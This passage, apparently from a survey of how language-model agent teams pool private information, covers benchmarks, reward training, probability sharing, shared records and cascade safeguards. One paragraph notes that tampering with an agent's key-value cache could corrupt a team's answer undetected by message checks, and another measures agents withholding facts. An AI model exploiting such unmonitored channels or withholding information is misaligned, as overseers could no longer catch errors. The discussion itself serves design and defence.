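Teams that spoke in a fixed order with no controller were right 26% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that had all the facts but didn't talk. With the fixed rules and the check, accuracy rose from 43% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's teams, but only from 19% to 29% for teams of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. On the harder travel-planning tasks, the best controller raised the average from 50% to 67%.

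The check seems to add almost nothing to accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven, because nearly all the scores with the check are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the researchers set aside 20 of the 65 tasks for practice. Even so, there is no sign of a large benefit, and the check adds many model calls. In a team of four, each trial takes six calls: one for the message, four for statements of belief and one to assess the message. Trying four actions therefore takes 24 calls for every message that enters the conversation, compared with six without the check and one in an ordinary discussion. The system's measure of length leaves out the discarded trials.

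It is also unclear how much it helps to choose the right action at the right moment. All four instructions ask the speaker for some form of evidence, and a standing instruction tells agents to share relevant facts. When the system picked at random among the actions that passed the check, Qwen3-8B's teams still succeeded 83% of the time in the two versions whose discussions lasted nearly ten rounds, and about 64% of the time in the two that stopped after roughly three and five rounds. By the system's own score, choosing the speaker was hardly better than taking turns, and removing any one action lowered performance by less than five percentage points on average.

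These results suggest that most of the gain comes from repeatedly asking for evidence. A simple test would be to have a team speak in a fixed order while receiving the same requests.

### Training agents to share

CoSIR, a method Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the model instead of the discussion. It rewards an agent for all three steps of pooling information: sharing useful facts, asking for them and using what it receives.

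The agents practise on a simple task in which a table rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is best. Two to four copies of the model each see part of the table and discuss it in ordinary language. Because every fact is an entry in the table, a program can calculate how likely each option is to be best, given what an agent has seen and heard.

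Chen and colleagues use this to define team surprisal:

Φ = −Σ log₂ Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the probability of the correct option given agent i's information, and the sum covers all the agents. A message's value is how much it lowers Φ. Suppose one agent reports a rating, which raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners. Each listener's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the message is worth two bits before some small adjustments. If both listeners already knew the rating, the message would be worth nothing. A question earns credit for how much a truthful reply would lower Φ. Agents also answer in private, and earn more if they choose the option their information favours and add up the ratings correctly.

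An agent also gets no points for a correct rating that it only guessed, and it loses points for inventing one. A true rating can temporarily make the best option look worse, but the program doesn't penalise an agent for reporting it, apart from a tiny deduction that applies to every statement. Otherwise, agents could learn to withhold the best option's weaknesses.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
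|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench score before training | 64.2% | 64.6% | 33.9% |
| Score after CoSIR | 75.0% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| Score after training on team outcomes alone | 67.3% | 66.5% | 41.2% |
| Private facts disclosed before training | 68.5% | 24.5% | 9.9% |
| Private facts disclosed after CoSIR | 74.3% | 33.9% | 15.3% |

After training, agents disclosed more of their private information, and earlier. Qwen3-8B's agents stated 69.0% of their private facts in their first messages, up from 61.1%. In one task, a team of four had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one warehouse had lost its backup generator and that another was the only one with a full staff. All four chose a third warehouse, which had lost half its roof. After training, both facts came up in the first round, and all four chose the fully staffed warehouse.

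Rewarding individual messages worked better for the two Qwen models than rewarding only the team's final result, but it did not for Gemma. Scores typically varied by two to six points between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Why withholding did not fall

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to label failures in conversations from HiddenBench and two other tasks. The share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed (18.5% to 18.7%), even though disclosure on HiddenBench had risen for all three models.

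The disclosure rate counts individual private facts, while the withholding rate relies on one label that GPT-5-mini gives to each whole conversation. A fact counts as disclosed if at least 60% of its main words appear in its holder's messages. If a team of four used to state two of its private facts and now states three, its disclosure rate rises from 50% to 75%, but GPT-5-mini could reasonably report withholding both times. The withholding rate also covers conversations outside HiddenBench, including a task in which a model solves mathematics problems with the help of a program that runs its calculations, so there are no private facts to divide among teammates. Word matching can also count a fact as disclosed when a message contains most of the right words but gets the fact wrong.

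Training took about 15 hours per model on a handful of specialised chips, and the trained agents need no extra model calls. Their scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than one percentage point. But a developer must be able to retrain the model, and Chen and colleagues tested the method only on small models. Their results can't be compared with those for Consilience, because the same models had very different baseline scores in the two studies. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues let the models reason at length before the final vote.

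### Sending beliefs instead of choices

Agents with too little room to send their facts can still send something more informative than a preferred option. Shi and colleagues proved that Alice and Bob get stuck if they announce only their choices but recover all the evidence if they announce exact probabilities. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that an agent is right about 70% of the times it says 70%. Within a conversation, they must also be calibrated given the previous speaker's number.

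In the earlier example, Alice announces 70%, and Bob's clue should move him to either 85% or 55%. Language models often state too much or too little confidence, and they tend to drift towards what the last speaker said. Shi and colleagues represent these two biases with

report = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

where p is the probability Bob should report and q is the one Alice just gave. A c below 1 makes him underconfident, and a positive λ pulls him towards Alice. If c is 0.4 and λ is 1, Bob says 84% when he should say 85%, and 72% when he should say 55%. Alice hears 72%, which is closer to 85% than to 55%, and draws the wrong conclusion about his clue. However, the two clues still lead to different numbers. Someone with a record of past conversations and their right answers could learn that 72% from Bob, after 70% from Alice, really means 55%.

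Shi and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this kind of correction after each message, and tested it on mazes. Two agents each saw half the squares of a six-by-six maze and took turns recommending the next move. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, sending uncorrected probabilities was no better than naming a move, and for GPT-4.1-mini it was only slightly better. After four rounds, each model solved at least twice the share of mazes with the correction as with uncorrected probabilities.

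Some of this gain has little to do with combining information. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any recommendation to go up or left with an even split between down and right. This rule worked about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

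The correction needs practice cases with known answers, and the researchers used 100 mazes. Asking a model the same question ten times and sending the frequencies of its answers needs no practice cases but takes ten times as many calls. This second method helped GPT-4.1-mini and made no difference to GPT-5.4-nano. Neither method can help with a problem like Chu and Shen's connectors, where each agent's honest estimate is 50% whatever it knows.

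Agents did even worse when they sent more text. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agents solved almost no mazes when they passed on their full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. A long message can contain the right information in a form the receiver can't use.

### Shared records

A shared record lets an agent look up what it missed or what a teammate is supposed to know. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested a shared record in 1,482 sessions. One AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated people on 38 archaeology questions that required data analysis. One simulated person had instructions to focus on data analysis, and the other to focus on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The simulated people ran on the same model as the agent, DeepSeek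 V3.2, so the results are about language-model agents.

In some sessions, the participants first agreed on a written record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. In others, certain actions needed a particular participant's approval. The full design combined the two, and the team itself decided which actions needed approval and from whom. The table shows scores out of 1 for a single agent and for teams of three.

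| Arrangement | Score | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.71 | None |
| Team with no added structure | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| Team with fixed approvals | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Team with a shared record | 0.69 | 15 |
| Team with a shared record and its own choice of approvals | 0.76 | 18 |

The full design did better than an unstructured team but used three times as many messages. Whether it beat one agent is less clear, since the standard errors are about 0.05. A shared record alone also lowered the average score in two-person teams with the researcher, from 0.68 to 0.64, though the drop could be due to chance.

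One task was to find the century in which copper had its first peak. In a two-person team without added structure, the data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to act on the request. It smoothed the data and submitted the ninth century BC, but the reference answer was the 35th. With the full design, the specialist checked the method before the agent calculated, and the team reached an answer that the data supported. The specialist spoke up both times, so the approvals seem to help teams use private information more than they help members disclose it.

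The record in this experiment listed expertise and responsibilities and stayed fixed once work began, so the experiment didn't test a board where agents log facts as they discover them. Theory suggests that such a board should keep the source of each fact, so that agents don't mistake three repetitions of one reading for three separate readings. The program that scores messages in CoSIR already does this. Each rating keeps its original speaker and an identifier when another agent repeats it, so the repetition doesn't count as new evidence. A simple list of everyone who knows a fact could do harm, because in Imel and colleagues' experiments such names led a model to give shared facts too much weight.

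### Passing on internal states

Agents can also share information without writing it down. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results as numbers in a key-value cache. One agent can send this cache to another with a short message, so the receiver continues from the sender's reading of a document, not just from a summary. In tests with small models, teams that shared caches answered more hidden-profile questions correctly than teams that shared only text.

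People can read and correct an entry on a shared board, but they can't read a cache. Someone who altered one agent's cache could ruin the team's answer while that agent's visible message still looked sensible, so checking the messages wouldn't catch the tampering. A cryptographic signature can show whether anyone changed the cache after it left the sender, but not whether the sender had misread the document.

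### Guarding against cascades

Agents that receive more facts may still set aside their own evidence when they see what others chose. Research on people and on cascades suggests several safeguards, though few have been tested directly on AI agents.

One design has agents answer independently before they see anyone else's choice. In the queue model, where each private signal is right 70% of the time, an endless queue settles on the right answer 84.5% of the time. If the first seven people choose in isolation and everyone after them sees all seven choices, later people start with seven pieces of evidence, and the queue settles on the right answer about 92% of the time. The drawback is that each of the first seven is right only 70% of the time.

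Choi and colleagues' results on voting give this some support, but their agents all had the same facts. In a hidden profile, where agents hold different facts, each agent should independently write down its evidence instead of its vote.

A second safeguard is to exchange evidence before anyone states a preference. This helped human groups, but we can only infer that it would help agents. Forced disclosure makes agents share facts early, but it also makes them share all their facts, so the effect of the order alone is unknown. An experiment could give agents the same facts and vary only whether they see the votes before the facts.

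A design could also hide how many agents support each option. Counts changed what agents recommended in Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment, but songs have no right answer, so the experiment can't show that hiding counts makes decisions more accurate. Babu and colleagues' Consilience hides each agent's stated beliefs from its teammates, although a request to challenge the leading option reveals which option that is. They didn't compare it with a version in which everyone sees the beliefs.

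Using different models in a team should reduce correlated errors, and Babu and colleagues tested teams of this kind. The table shows how often teams of four chose correctly on 58 HiddenBench tasks under two of the controllers.

| Team | Fixed rules | Language model that can call a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Qwen3-32B | 95% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Mistral-24B | 88–97% | 83–93% |
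| The same team with Qwen3-0.6B in place of Qwen3-8B | 90% | 76% |

The ranges in the second row come from giving the same four models different places in the team, which changed the private facts each one held. Mixed teams did no better overall than four copies of a strong model. This isn't surprising, because solving a hidden profile requires every agent to share its own fact, and a weak model may fail to do so. Mixing models is more likely to help when all the agents have the same evidence and might misjudge it in the same way. These experiments did not measure whether agents followed one another, so they provide no evidence about cascades.

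### One agent with all the facts

A developer could also avoid the problem by giving all the facts to one agent, so that no agent has to choose which facts to share. On HiddenBench, such agents did far better than teams that had to pool the facts in an ordinary discussion, and Kotalwar and colleagues' unstructured teams of three scored below one agent. A single agent also uses roughly a quarter as many tokens as a team, according to Anthropic's figures.

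Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for single agents in June 2025. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), by the company's co-founder Walden Yan, set out the principles "Share context" and "Actions carry implicit decisions". *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a write-up of an interview with Yan, likens splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone and uses a copy of the game Flappy Bird as an example. If one agent drew the scenery and another drew the bird, each would have to choose a style, a scale and a way for the bird to move. The agents might not think of these choices as facts to report, even though their work would have to fit together. This is a harder problem than a hidden profile, because asking agents to share all their facts might not reveal such choices.

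Anthropic took a more favourable view of teams that same month in a description of its own research system. It recommended them for valuable tasks that involve a lot of parallel work, more information than fits in one context, or many complex tools. The two companies had different work in mind, so they disagreed less than this suggests. Two agents editing the same program can easily make incompatible choices, a problem they can avoid when searching separate archives.

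Yan and Anthropic later moved closer together. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), published ten months after the first essay, describes some arrangements that do work. According to a summary by the blog gu-log, the main rule is that only one agent at a time writes, while others advise. One arrangement uses a reviewer that starts with a clean context. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change to a program, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer is useful partly because it doesn't share the writer's context, so it is less likely to inherit the writer's assumptions. The same blog reports that a later guide from Anthropic supports using several agents in only three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one context, when work can run in parallel, and when agents need to specialise.

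### When the facts can't go in one place

Using a single agent isn't always possible, because a large program or archive may not fit in one context. Even when everything fits, the agent may fail to use it, as usually happened with the largest datasets in SILO-BENCH. On HiddenBench, steered teams beat single agents that had all the information by 13 percentage points, but the teams used many more model calls. A fair comparison would give the single agent as many calls as the team and let it check its own work.

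Privacy and access rules also limit sharing, and a larger context doesn't remove them. For example, two hospitals may be unable to pool patient records, or a company may bar its sales agent from reading salary files. Forced disclosure, shared boards and cache-sharing could all break such rules. A request for one specific fact reveals less, and the agent that holds the fact can refuse.

Sharing only a probability can still reveal the evidence behind it. In the example of Alice and Bob, exact probabilities work so well because Alice can deduce Bob's clue from his number. With Chu and Shen's connectors, an estimate of 50% reveals nothing, but it also doesn't help anyone decide. The final answer can also reveal a private fact. If there are only two types of connector, an agent that knows its own type and learns whether the two match can work out the other type. Keeping each agent's type secret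 from the other would require sending the final answer to someone who knows neither type.
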